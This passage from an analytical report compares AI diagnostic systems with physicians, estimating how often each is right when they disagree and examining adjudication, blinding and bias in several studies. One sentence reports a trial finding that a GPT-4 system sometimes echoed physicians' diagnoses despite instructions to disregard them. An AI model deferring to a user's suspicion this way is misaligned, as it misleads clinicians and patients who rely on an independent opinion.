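| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 53%, 62% |

The share is lowest if o1 and the physician were never both wrong about the same patient. It is highest, at 100% in every row, if o1 was right about every patient whom the physician got right.

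Neither extreme is likely. With independent errors, o1's share at triage would be 62% against physician 1 and 67% against physician 2. If their errors overlapped as much as MIRA's and the physicians' did, it would be about 67% and 73%. By admission, physician 1 was nearly as accurate as o1, and the same calculation gives only 56%. When o1 disagreed with a physician, it therefore seems to have been more likely to be right at triage, when both knew least about the patient. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

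The model's accuracy when it disagrees with a physician is even harder to determine, because two lists of diagnoses can differ when both are right. Even if that never happened, the published triage accuracies would be consistent with the model being right in anywhere from 26% to 100% of its disagreements with physician 1.

Grading was also noisy, with the two physicians who scored the lists giving the same score in 54% of cases. Random grading errors would tend to pull o1's share towards 50%, because when both sides were right or both were wrong, an error can make either one look like the only one that was right. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher than these estimates.

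The same paper does compare two models case by case. Across 70 published cases, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17, worse on 5, and equally well on 48. A similar breakdown for o1 and each physician would have shown how often o1 was right when they disagreed about these 76 patients.

The paper's other experiments involve hundreds of physicians, but most of these experiments award points for reasoning or management instead of marking each case right or wrong. On six diagnostic vignettes, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. On another set of cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook.

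In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to generate a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point themselves. Emergency physicians often have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and they can get these right without knowing the final diagnosis.

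### Newer models and Polish primary care

The results for MIRA and o1 come from 2024 models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 150 invented primary care patients, in Polish. As in the MIRA study, a language model played the patient and revealed facts when asked. Eight physicians (five specialists and three residents) took 30 cases each in Warsaw on 17 May 2026. Doctorina, a commercial system for patients that runs on several OpenAI models from 2025, took all 150 cases the same day. Four general-purpose models were tested on 3 and 4 August.

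Clinicians wrote each case with one designated diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives. The third column of the table covers cases where either the system or the physicians were right, but not both. It gives the lowest possible share of those cases in which the system was right, counting only the designated diagnosis as correct (calculated for this report).

| | Named the designated diagnosis first | Lowest possible share against physicians | Named the designated diagnosis or an accepted alternative first |
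|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 74% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 78.7% | 70% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0% | 64% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 70.7% | 61% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 66.7% | 57% | 78.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | | 85.0% |

These lower limits are slightly higher than the accuracies alone would give, because in seven cases all five AI systems and every physician who saw the case were wrong. An exact count could be made from the ratings that accompany the paper.

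When accepted alternatives count as correct, as in the last column, the physicians move ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but stay behind Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. A model less accurate than the physicians must be right in fewer than half of the cases where only one of them was right. Here GPT-5.6 Sol's share could be at most 45% and Gemini's at most 41%. About two thirds of the physicians' misses on the stricter measure were diagnoses that the case authors considered reasonable. Many of these disagreements were therefore about which plausible condition to put first, and a physician could often have reasonably kept her own answer.

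The eight physicians varied a great deal. Out of 30 cases, Doctorina identified the designated diagnosis in 2 more cases than one physician (6.7 percentage points) and 14 more than another (46.7 points). An average share for all eight would be a poor guide for either of these two.

In the Polish study, the physicians' accuracy dropped from 63.9% on the simplest cases to 36.7% on the most complex, while Doctorina's stayed at about 80%. If errors were independent within each level, Doctorina's share of the cases where only one side was right would rise from 74% to 87%. This is the opposite of the invented example earlier, in which the model's share fell on the hard cases. But there were only 15 cases at the highest level, and the data are also compatible with a constant lead.

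When Doctorina was run twice on the same 150 cases, its first diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other for 22 of them. Technical failures explain some of these changes, but 17 occurred among the 143 cases where both runs produced valid output. A physician who disagreed with Doctorina in one of those 17 cases might have agreed with it if she had asked again.

Readers have good reason to be cautious about this study. Six of its nine authors have ties to Doctorina, and the reviewers who marked the answers could see the source of each one. Of the four Doctorina runs, the researchers excluded two because they came from a different branch of the software, and used the remaining run with fewer technical failures for the main result. They also chose the main outcome after collecting the data. A vendor has no obvious reason to flatter its competitors, so the results for Claude Opus 5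 and Kimi K3 may be less vulnerable to bias than Doctorina's, but weak performance by the physicians would make every AI system look better.

### Physicians without books or colleagues

The Warsaw physicians had about six hours for 30 cases, or 12 minutes each, and could not look anything up. According to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work on a diagnosis together, improved accuracy and cost efficiency on complex written cases. The physicians in Microsoft's evaluation of it also had no colleagues or reference works to consult. Such results are hard to apply to practice because a physician with a complex case would normally read about it or ask someone.

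If physicians were better informed, the model would be right in a smaller share of the cases where only one of them is right. Claude Opus 5 was right 74% of the time and the physicians 57%. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in 68% of those cases. If access to references had raised the physicians' accuracy to 67%, that share would be 58%. The ten-point improvement is hypothetical, but it shows how much of a model's apparent advantage in disagreements could depend on the test conditions.

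### The evidence on the other side

A 2025 meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues was less favourable to the models. According to a summary by Nkansah and colleagues, it combined 83 studies and found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, or between AI and non-expert physicians, but the models did worse than expert physicians. If the models also did worse when they and the experts answered the same cases, the experts were right in more than half of the cases that only one of them got right.

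The age of the models explains part of the contrast. The meta-analysis came out before any of the four general-purpose models in the Polish study existed, so it doesn't cover them. But MIRA and o1 rely on models from 2024, which can't be much newer than the latest ones the meta-analysis could have covered. The type of physician probably matters too, because an expert diagnosing within her own specialty is harder to outperform than a hospital specialist working through eight common emergencies in a chat window.

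Takita and colleagues judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. This weakens the finding that experts did better than the models, but it is no reason to assume that the models did better.

In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested general-purpose models on cases derived from real patient data. Nkansah and colleagues report that those models did worse than physicians, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step. MIRA's developers used the same database and adapted the earlier study's method of preparing cases, but MIRA did better than physicians while gathering information step by step. The physicians and some of the diseases were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a newer model with better tools can outperform physicians on similar patients where older models did worse, and that a claim comparing models with physicians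 is of little use without a date.

### The results together

The table below gives published counts where they exist and otherwise the range that the accuracies allow. For studies without counts, the last column estimates the share by assuming the overlap seen with MIRA, which had about a quarter fewer cases where only one side was right than independent errors would produce. These estimates are rough because the assumption comes from a single study. They also depend on each study's definition of a right answer, which is a list of diagnoses for o1 and a single diagnosis for the others.

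| Study | Model | Compared with | Only model right, only physician right | Model's share of one-right cases | Estimate at MIRA's overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* | MIRA (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | Board-certified physicians | 48, 18 | 73% | |
| *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* | MIRA (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | Mixed-seniority physicians | 64, 14 | 82% | |
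| Brodeur and colleagues, triage | o1 | Attending physician 1 | | 58% to 100% | 67% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, triage | o1 | Attending physician 2 | | 60% to 100% | 73% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, admission | o1 | Attending physician 1 | | 53% to 100% | 56% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, admission | o1 | Attending physician 2 | | 62% to 100% | 71% |
| Nkansah and colleagues | Doctorina | Primary care physicians | | 74% to 100% | 87% |
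| Nkansah and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Primary care physicians | | 70% to 100% | 82% |
| Nkansah and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Primary care physicians | | 64% to 100% | 75% |
| Nkansah and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Primary care physicians | | 61% to 100% | 70% |
| Nkansah and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Primary care physicians | | 57% to 100% | 64% |

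## How often do reviewers side with the model in real consultations?

Most patients in ordinary care never get a definitive diagnosis. A sore throat goes away, and nobody finds out whether a virus or a bacterium caused it. Researchers who study real consultations therefore tend to have other physicians judge who was right. In two urgent care studies where physicians reviewed every disagreement, they preferred the AI in about 65% and 80% of the cases in which they had a preference, or about 48% and 36% of all disagreements. The reviewers in both studies could tell which answer came from the AI.

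### How adjudication works

Reviewers' verdicts depend on whether they judge both answers on the information the AI had or on everything that came out during the consultation. If a patient mentions a new symptom only to the physician, reviewers who read the whole transcript may mark the AI down for missing information it never received.

Knowing which notes the AI wrote can also bias reviewers. A reviewer who distrusts AI may look harder for its mistakes, and one who works for its developer may look less hard. Even without labels, reviewers can sometimes guess the source, because AI systems tend to write longer and more uniform notes than busy clinicians do.

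A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, that they give the same diagnosis in different words, or that the reviewer couldn't decide between them. When a paper puts all of these into one "equivalent" category, readers can't tell how many real disagreements remained.

When reviewers disagree, a study can take the majority view, take the median score, or count each vote as a fraction of a case. The method affects the reported figure. If three reviewers each independently preferred the AI 65% of the time, the AI would get 65% of the votes but win 72% of the cases by majority.

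### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

Zeltzer and colleagues studied a system that K Health developed by combining several machine-learning classifiers, trained on the records of a telehealth clinic, with rules drawn from medical guidelines. The system was not a language model, so the results may not apply to language models, but they are still useful because the adjudication was unusually thorough.

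The study covered visits between 12 June and 14 July 2024. The researchers chose five groups of symptoms (respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental) on which the system had already shown high accuracy. Of the 639 visits with complete records, they excluded 133 in which the system withheld its recommendations because it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department. They also excluded 45 that a non-physician had handled. The remaining 461 visits were therefore a favourable test of the system.

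A visit counted as a match only if the AI and the physician agreed on the type of diagnosis, the prescription (including the dose), the laboratory tests and the referrals. They differed on at least one of these in 199 visits. Some of these disagreements may have been only about a dose or a laboratory test, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from tests of diagnostic accuracy.

The reviewers were four physicians with at least ten years of experience. Two of them independently spent about 20 minutes reading each case, including the patient's intake answers and a transcript of the video visit. They scored the AI and the physician separately as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores for either one were more than one level apart, a third reviewer joined and the three discussed the case. Each then recorded a final score, which did not have to match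 the others'.

The reviewers needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 disagreements, but in only 2 of the 85 matching visits they checked. So in more than half of the disagreements, two experienced physicians gave initial scores as far apart as "optimal" and "inadequate". Their final scores agreed well (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they had already discussed the most contested cases.

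Over all 461 visits, the reviewers scored the AI higher in 20.8%, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in 67.9%, counting split votes as fractions of a visit. If they scored the two equally whenever the recommendations matched, the AI scored higher in about 48% of the 199 disagreements, the physician in 26%, and neither in 26% (calculated here). Excluding ties, the AI scored higher in 65%.

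Zeltzer and colleagues looked more closely at 111 disagreements where the scores differed and at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI was better in 71, or 64% (95% interval roughly 55% to 72%, calculated here), and the physician in 40. The AI's advantage was about the same whether or not minor differences were counted.

In about 5% of all visits, the reviewers scored both the AI's and the physician's recommendations as inadequate or worse, so picking the better one would not have been enough.

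The results varied widely by symptom. The last column and last row of this table are calculated from the published figures, and the visit counts include the study's weighting.

| Symptom | Visits | AI better | Physician better | AI's share of unequal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 89 | 40.8% | 9.2% | 82% |
| Respiratory | 299 | 15.9% | 11.7% | 58% |
| Vaginal | 32 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 50% |
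| Eye and dental | 41 | about 18% | about 11% | about 62% |

Urinary symptoms made up less than a fifth of the visits but produced nearly two thirds of the AI's net lead, partly because reviewers faulted physicians for treating recurrent infections without a urine test. For respiratory symptoms, by far the largest group, the AI's lead was small and could be due to chance. The overall figure of 65% is therefore not a reliable guide for a physician who mostly sees coughs and colds.

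K Health funded the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and conduct the adjudication. Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic in a joint venture with the company. Two academic researchers were responsible for the study design, and one of them supervised the statistics. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI because the AI's and the physicians' were formatted differently.

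The treating physicians had to scroll down to find the AI's advice, so many of them may never have seen it.

The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* rates the study's risk of bias as high for several of these reasons. It still describes the AI as "more accurate" in 20.8% of visits, which goes beyond the evidence because nobody followed up with the patients.

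### Doctronic

In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) tested Doctronic, a system that does use language models. It has more than 100 agents with separate clinical roles. It interviews a patient by text chat, then writes a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. The study used 500 consecutive urgent care telehealth visits in the United States from the first week of March 2025. In each visit, the patient chatted with Doctronic first, and a clinician then received its note and saw the patient by video.

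GPT-4 compared the two notes for each patient and found that the top diagnoses matched in 81% of visits. A single board-certified physician then reviewed the 97 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as different, and reached these verdicts:

- Doctronic's note was better in 35.
- The clinician's note was better in 9.
- The diagnoses were actually the same in 36.
- The reviewer could not decide in 17.

Doctronic's share of the disagreements depends on which of these pairs are included.

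| Pairs included | Doctronic better | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 that GPT-4 marked as different | 36% | 9% |
| The 61 with different diagnoses | 57% | 15% |
| The 44 in which the reviewer chose a side | 80% | 20% |

The 80% therefore applies only to pairs in which the reviewer had a preference (95% interval 65% to 89%, calculated here). Doctronic did better in just over a third of all pairs marked as different. The 57% is probably the most useful of the three figures for a clinician who sees that Doctronic's diagnosis differs from hers, because it excludes pairs in which there was nothing to disagree about.

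In their abstract, Hayat and colleagues call the diagnoses "equivalent" in all the remaining cases. That is fair for the 36 pairs that GPT-4 had failed to recognize as matches, such as "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis", but misleading for the 17 undecided pairs. The paper's example of an undecided pair is contact dermatitis, a skin reaction, and mild cellulitis, a bacterial infection, and a patient would want to know which one she had.

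GPT-4 could also have marked some real disagreements as matches. The physician reviewed only the pairs that GPT-4 marked as different, so any such disagreements are missing from the table.

The paper is inconsistent about blinding. The abstract refers to "blinded LLM-based adjudication and expert human review", and the introduction also mentions blinded experts. But according to the methods section, blinding the physician "proved impractical" because Doctronic's notes were recognisable after a few pairs. GPT-4 may have been blinded, but in this comparison it judged only whether the diagnoses matched. One physician, who could tell the notes apart, made every judgement about which was better. All of the paper's authors own equity in Doctronic.

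Bias alone would erase Doctronic's lead only if it accounted for 13 of the 35 verdicts in Doctronic's favour. In the study by Zeltzer and colleagues, it would have to account for about 16 of 71. Neither seems impossible, though a reviewer would have to be quite partial to get that many wrong in the same direction.

The reviewer was also judging notes, and Doctronic's were more complete. In one example, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic listed kidney stones and a kidney infection as the most likely causes and proposed urine tests and a scan. The clinician wrote "flank pain" as the diagnosis, recommended ibuprofen and told her which symptoms to watch for. The reviewer understandably preferred Doctronic's note, but nobody reported what was actually wrong with the woman.

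In another example, Doctronic's first diagnosis was a viral sore throat, while the clinician diagnosed strep. Only the clinician's note mentions her most useful evidence, that the patient's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier. The reviewer rated neither note as better.

Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy" and that reading Doctronic's note first may have influenced the clinicians. As at Cedars-Sinai, any good suggestions that clinicians adopted would not have been counted as disagreements. This bias makes the company's results in disagreements look worse, unlike most of the other biases.

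### Studies that hid the source

Two 2026 studies of language models did not tell reviewers which answers came from the model, and neither found an overall advantage for the model. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Between April and November 2025, 98 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their physicians could read the transcript, which included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

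Three physician reviewers scored each case, and the researchers used the median score. They found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the management plans. The physicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had less information than the physicians because it had no access to medical records and could not examine anyone.

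To disguise the source, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite both management plans in the same format. They then asked the reviewers to guess which was which. The reviewers guessed in 84% of cases, and the paper reports that they were right in "only 59%" of all cases, including those where they didn't guess. About 70% of the guesses were therefore right (calculated here), compared with 50% for a coin toss, so the disguise only partly worked.

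Cutting the lists may also have put AMIE at a disadvantage. If a physician wrote down only one diagnosis, the reviewers saw only AMIE's first. AMIE's full list contained the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, its first three suggestions for 75%, and its first suggestion for 56%.

Three internists decided the final diagnoses after reading eight weeks of each patient's later records, without seeing AMIE's output. This is close to what one would want for settling disagreements between AMIE and the physicians, but no test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. When a complaint cleared up without further care, the final diagnosis was the one the physician had made at the visit, so the physician would automatically count as correct. The researchers also measured only AMIE's accuracy against the final diagnoses. Measuring the physicians' accuracy in the 46 confirmed cases as well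 would show how often each was right when they disagreed, although the sample would be small.

*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with a tumour board, a panel of specialists who plan cancer treatment together. The board discussed 242 patients with gynaecological cancers at a Turkish university hospital in 2024 and 2025. Two oncologists scored every recommendation from 1 to 5 without knowing whether it came from the board or ChatGPT-5. They gave the board the top score in 71% of their ratings and ChatGPT-5 in 57%. The board's average score was about 94% of the maximum, and ChatGPT-5's was about 90%.

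That is a fairly small gap against a panel of specialists, but averages don't show who was better when the two disagreed. The paper also reports "concordance" between the board and the model, but it gives a separate value for each oncologist. Concordance therefore seems to measure whether an oncologist gave both recommendations the same score, and two quite different treatments can both score 5.

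The researchers also gave ChatGPT-5 each case three times on the same day, and its core recommendation stayed the same in only 37% of cases. As with Doctorina, asking again could therefore have changed which cases counted as disagreements.

These two studies don't prove that the preference for AI in the urgent care studies came from a lack of blinding. The systems, patients and physicians were all different, and a tumour board is much harder to outperform than one clinician on a video call.

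*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* used a better design, but the tool it evaluated, which looks for signs of active disease in retinal scans, is not a language model. Three senior specialists regraded every case in which the tool and the treating clinician had disagreed, without knowing what either had decided. They graded the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and finally with the full clinical record. The researchers used the final grade as the reference standard. The specialists also regraded 25 cases in which the tool and the clinician had agreed.

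These specialists gave their own answer instead of choosing between two notes, so the style of a note could not influence them. The three stages can also show whether one side misread the scan or lacked information. A study of language models in urgent care could copy most of this design.

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes another way to hide the source. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient encounters. For each encounter, they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, which came from one of two models or from the clinician who had treated the patient. They marked what they disagreed with or found missing. Seeing only one list per encounter gave them less chance to spot the AI by comparison. But the design compares average numbers of objections, so it can't show which side was right about a particular patient.

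### When the expert's decision is the answer key

Many studies of real patients score the model by how often it matches the expert, without adjudicating who was right. *Artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery consultations*, for instance, rated the chatbot Scholar GPT on 81 consultations, with full marks for complete agreement with the surgeon. The chatbot had high concordance in 57% of them. This scoring penalizes the model for every disagreement, including any in which the surgeon was wrong.

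The same problem affects the 102,059 virtual primary care visits described earlier, in which clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time. Treating the clinicians' choice as correct means counting the AI as wrong in the other visits, nearly 40,000 of them, even if its diagnosis was right. The 60.9% could equally be too high, because the clinicians could see the AI's suggestions, which may have influenced them. According to the systematic review, when reviewers of these visits agreed on a diagnosis, the AI's list always contained it, but those visits were probably the easier ones.

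*Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (Tini, Novi and colleagues, 2025) compares ChatGPT-4 with an Italian hospital's tumour board on whether 101 patients with brain or spinal cord tumours should have radiotherapy. The board discussed these patients between May 2024 and May 2025. The model matched the board in 76% of cases. In 18 of the 24 disagreements, it recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. The paper treats the board's decisions as correct and concludes that the model is biased towards overtreatment.

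By that standard, the model was right in none of the 24 disagreements. But the study also collected two other opinions, and we can use the published figures to estimate roughly how often the model was right according to each.

An experienced radiation oncologist reviewed the same case summaries as the model without knowing what the model or the board had decided. The specialist agreed with the board in 90% of cases and with the model in 79%. Since the question had only two answers, these rates mean that the specialist sided with the model in about 6 of the 24 disagreements and with the board in about 18 (calculated here). By this small blinded adjudication, the model was right in about 25% of the disagreements (95% interval 12% to 45%). The specialist and the board may share habits that the model doesn't have, but the board's decisions were clearly not arbitrary.

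The other opinion came from European treatment guidelines, which gave a clear recommendation in the simpler cases. In those cases, the model never recommended radiotherapy when the guidelines did not. Only 7 of the 18 supposed overtreatments were in the more complex cases, or up to 12 if every case missing from the subgroup analyses was a complex case counted as overtreatment. By this report's calculation, between 5 and 11 of the 18 were therefore simpler cases in which the guidelines also recommended radiotherapy.

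The board could still have been right about these patients. Tini and colleagues found that it often omitted radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended, and they attribute this to experts tailoring treatment to the individual. Neither a guideline nor a model given a short summary can account for everything about a frail patient. Still, "overtreatment" is an odd term for following the guidelines, and only the patients' outcomes could show whose advice was better.

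*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, a 2026 study of 120 patients at a lung clinic, compared the diagnoses of physicians and three models with a separate reference diagnosis. The physicians matched it in 90.8% of cases, ChatGPT-5.2 in 65.0%, Microsoft Copilot in 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 48.3%. The study also reports how often each model matched the physicians. From these figures, we calculated to within a few cases how often each side was right when they disagreed, assuming that two diagnoses that match the reference also match each other.

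| Model | Disagreements with the physicians | Model right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 46 | 4 to 7 | 35 to 38 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 44 | 0 to 5 | 33 to 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 2 to 6 | 53 to 57 |

ChatGPT-5.2 was therefore right in only 9% to 15% of its disagreements with these physicians, far below the shares in urgent care. The reference may have favoured the physicians, since the study classes it as a physician diagnosis too. But the result is roughly what the formulas predict for a model with 65% accuracy and physicians with 91%. These physicians worked in a specialist clinic and saw the patient in person. Even if reviewers prefer a model's answer to a telehealth clinician's hurried note, the model could still be wrong nearly every time it contradicts physicians like these.

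## Did physicians fail to benefit because they discounted the model's dissent?

Discounting the model's dissent probably explains only part of physicians' failure to benefit. The claim goes back to a 2023 trial in which GPT-4 far outscored physicians on written cases, yet physicians who could consult it scored hardly better than those who couldn't. One of the researchers said afterwards that the physicians hadn't listened when the model disagreed with them. But the trial didn't record individual disagreements, and physicians in several later trials did benefit. In the most direct measurement, a 2026 study of dermatology questions, physicians adopted about two thirds of the correct answers that contradicted their own, and they would have done somewhat better by following the model every time.

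### The trial behind the claim

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians in November and December 2023, about half of them residents. All of them could use their normal reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report, describes one of these cases. A 76-year-old man had severe pain in his back, buttocks and calves a few days after doctors had used a balloon to widen one of his coronary arteries. Fragments of cholesterol had broken off inside an artery and blocked other vessels.

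The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated lead over the unaided physicians was 16 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 30).

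These scores cover much more than the final diagnosis. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The final diagnosis was worth 2 of the 19 points, and the findings for and against were worth 12 (calculated here from the scoring rules). A lead of 16 percentage points is about 3 points out of 19, so a physician could have reached the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in every case and still fallen that far behind by writing less. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, said in *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that once people feel they have a diagnosis, they may not spend time explaining how they got there.

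On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with unaided physicians (interval 0.9 to 4.0). If unaided physicians were hypothetically right 70% of the time, those with GPT-4 would be right 82% of the time, with an interval from 68% to 90%. So the trial found no clear benefit for the final diagnosis, but it can't rule out a large one.

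Goh and colleagues scored only the physicians' final answers, so we can't tell from their study whether physicians discounted GPT-4's dissent. A physician who ended with the wrong diagnosis might have rejected a correct one from GPT-4, received a wrong one, or never asked for one. Measuring discounting requires a study in which physicians answer, see the model's answer, and then revise their own.

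### What the researchers saw in the chat logs

Adam Rodman, an internist who helped design Goh and colleagues' trial, read the physicians' saved conversations with GPT-4 after seeing the results. "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with," he said, according to The Star. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center and was not involved in the trial, thought this made sense because people are generally overconfident when they think they are right. Rodman's observation also fits earlier evidence that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight.

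Rodman's account deserves to be taken seriously because he had read the logs, but he didn't say how often physicians dismissed GPT-4's suggestions or how often the dismissed suggestions were correct. Stanford HAI similarly concludes, from the scores alone, that many physicians must have disagreed with GPT-4's diagnosis or not taken it into account, because they scored so far below it. That doesn't follow, since the scores would be the same if physicians had used GPT-4 poorly for any other reason. Goh and colleagues suggest in the paper that the gap may be due to prompting, because GPT-4's output depends on how the user phrases the request.

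Chen also noticed in the logs that many physicians had used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking for instance whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction had pasted in the whole case and asked for a complete answer. Physicians who never asked GPT-4 for a diagnosis could not have discounted its disagreement with theirs.

Poor prompting may not be the whole explanation either. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined how physicians entered cases into GPT-4 during two randomised trials. They pasted in the whole case, pasted in parts of it, wrote a summary, or typed short queries. No approach was associated with higher scores. If pasting in the whole case produced answers that scored close to GPT-4's own 92%, the physicians who did this should have scored higher, unless they made little use of those answers. The finding could therefore support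 Rodman's account. But the physicians chose their own approach, and they may have been more likely to paste in the cases they found hard, which would hide a benefit.

GPT-4 may also have disagreed with physicians too rarely. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), found that a GPT-4 system sometimes followed the physician's diagnoses when it received them first, even when instructed to disregard them. The 48% and 3% overlap figures given earlier come from this trial. If a physician in the 2023 trial told GPT-4 what she suspected, it could have agreed with her even when she was wrong.

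Finally, the trial was small. GPT-4 answered each of the six cases three times, so its median of 92% rests on 18 answers. The cases were also ready-made summaries, and Ethan Goh himself said the information "was prepared in a way that doesn't mimic real life", according to Advisory Board's *Doctors vs. AI*.

### Trials in which physicians did benefit

Goh and Chen's group ran a second trial at almost the same time and got quite different results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, tested 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024. They decided on treatment and further tests for five written cases that revealed information in steps. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the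 same as the physicians who used it.

These physicians used the same model and had received only basic training. If physicians in general ignored GPT-4's answers or couldn't prompt it, these physicians should have scored well below it too.

However, the scoring made it easier to benefit. Correct suggestions earned points and wrong ones were not penalized, so a physician could simply add GPT-4's ideas to her own, a much smaller concession than abandoning a diagnosis. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). The physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes more on each case, but adjusting for time made less difference.

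The trial by Everett and colleagues is a closer comparison with the 2023 result because it used the same six cases and scoring. The researchers recruited 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025 and built a custom version of GPT-4 for them. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before writing their own, while the other answered first and then gave GPT-4 both the case and their answers. The researchers designed the system to list where the physician and the model agreed and disagreed, and to comment on each diagnosis.

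Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising. The baseline was 75%. GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. The two workflows' scores did not differ significantly from each other or from the score of GPT-4 alone.

The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them, so some of their 6.8-point gain could come from taking a second look. The other group's 9.9-point gain avoids this problem because it compares different physicians, not the same physicians before and after.

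Everett and colleagues also counted how often the combined score for the final diagnosis and next steps changed after physicians saw GPT-4's response. It rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in this group wrote nothing to GPT-4 beyond the required input, yet all of them changed some of their answers. Physicians using this system were clearly willing to revise, but a score could rise because of an added blood test as easily as a new diagnosis, so these counts don't show how the physicians handled disagreements.

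The unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone both scored about the same as in the 2023 trial, so the larger benefit must come from something else that changed. The physicians pasted in whole cases, the system pointed out disagreements, and the participants were more used to generative AI. Everett and colleagues attribute the benefit to the collaborative design, which seems plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of showing physicians a disagreement from the effect of giving GPT-4 the full case.

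### A direct test in dermatology

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the answer-and-revise design that the 2023 trial lacked. After registering their plan in June 2026, they gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that runs on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

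That produced 736 decisions. The table is calculated here from the published counts.

| First answers | Decisions | Physician right in the end | Physician wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All | 736 | 608 | 128 |

When only one of CORA and the physician was right, it was CORA in 78% of cases (171 of 219). The 95% interval would be 72% to 83% if the decisions were independent, but it should be somewhat wider because up to three physicians answered each question. Across all disagreements, CORA was right between 65% and 78% of the time, depending on how many of the 44 cases where both were wrong involved different wrong options (all calculated here).

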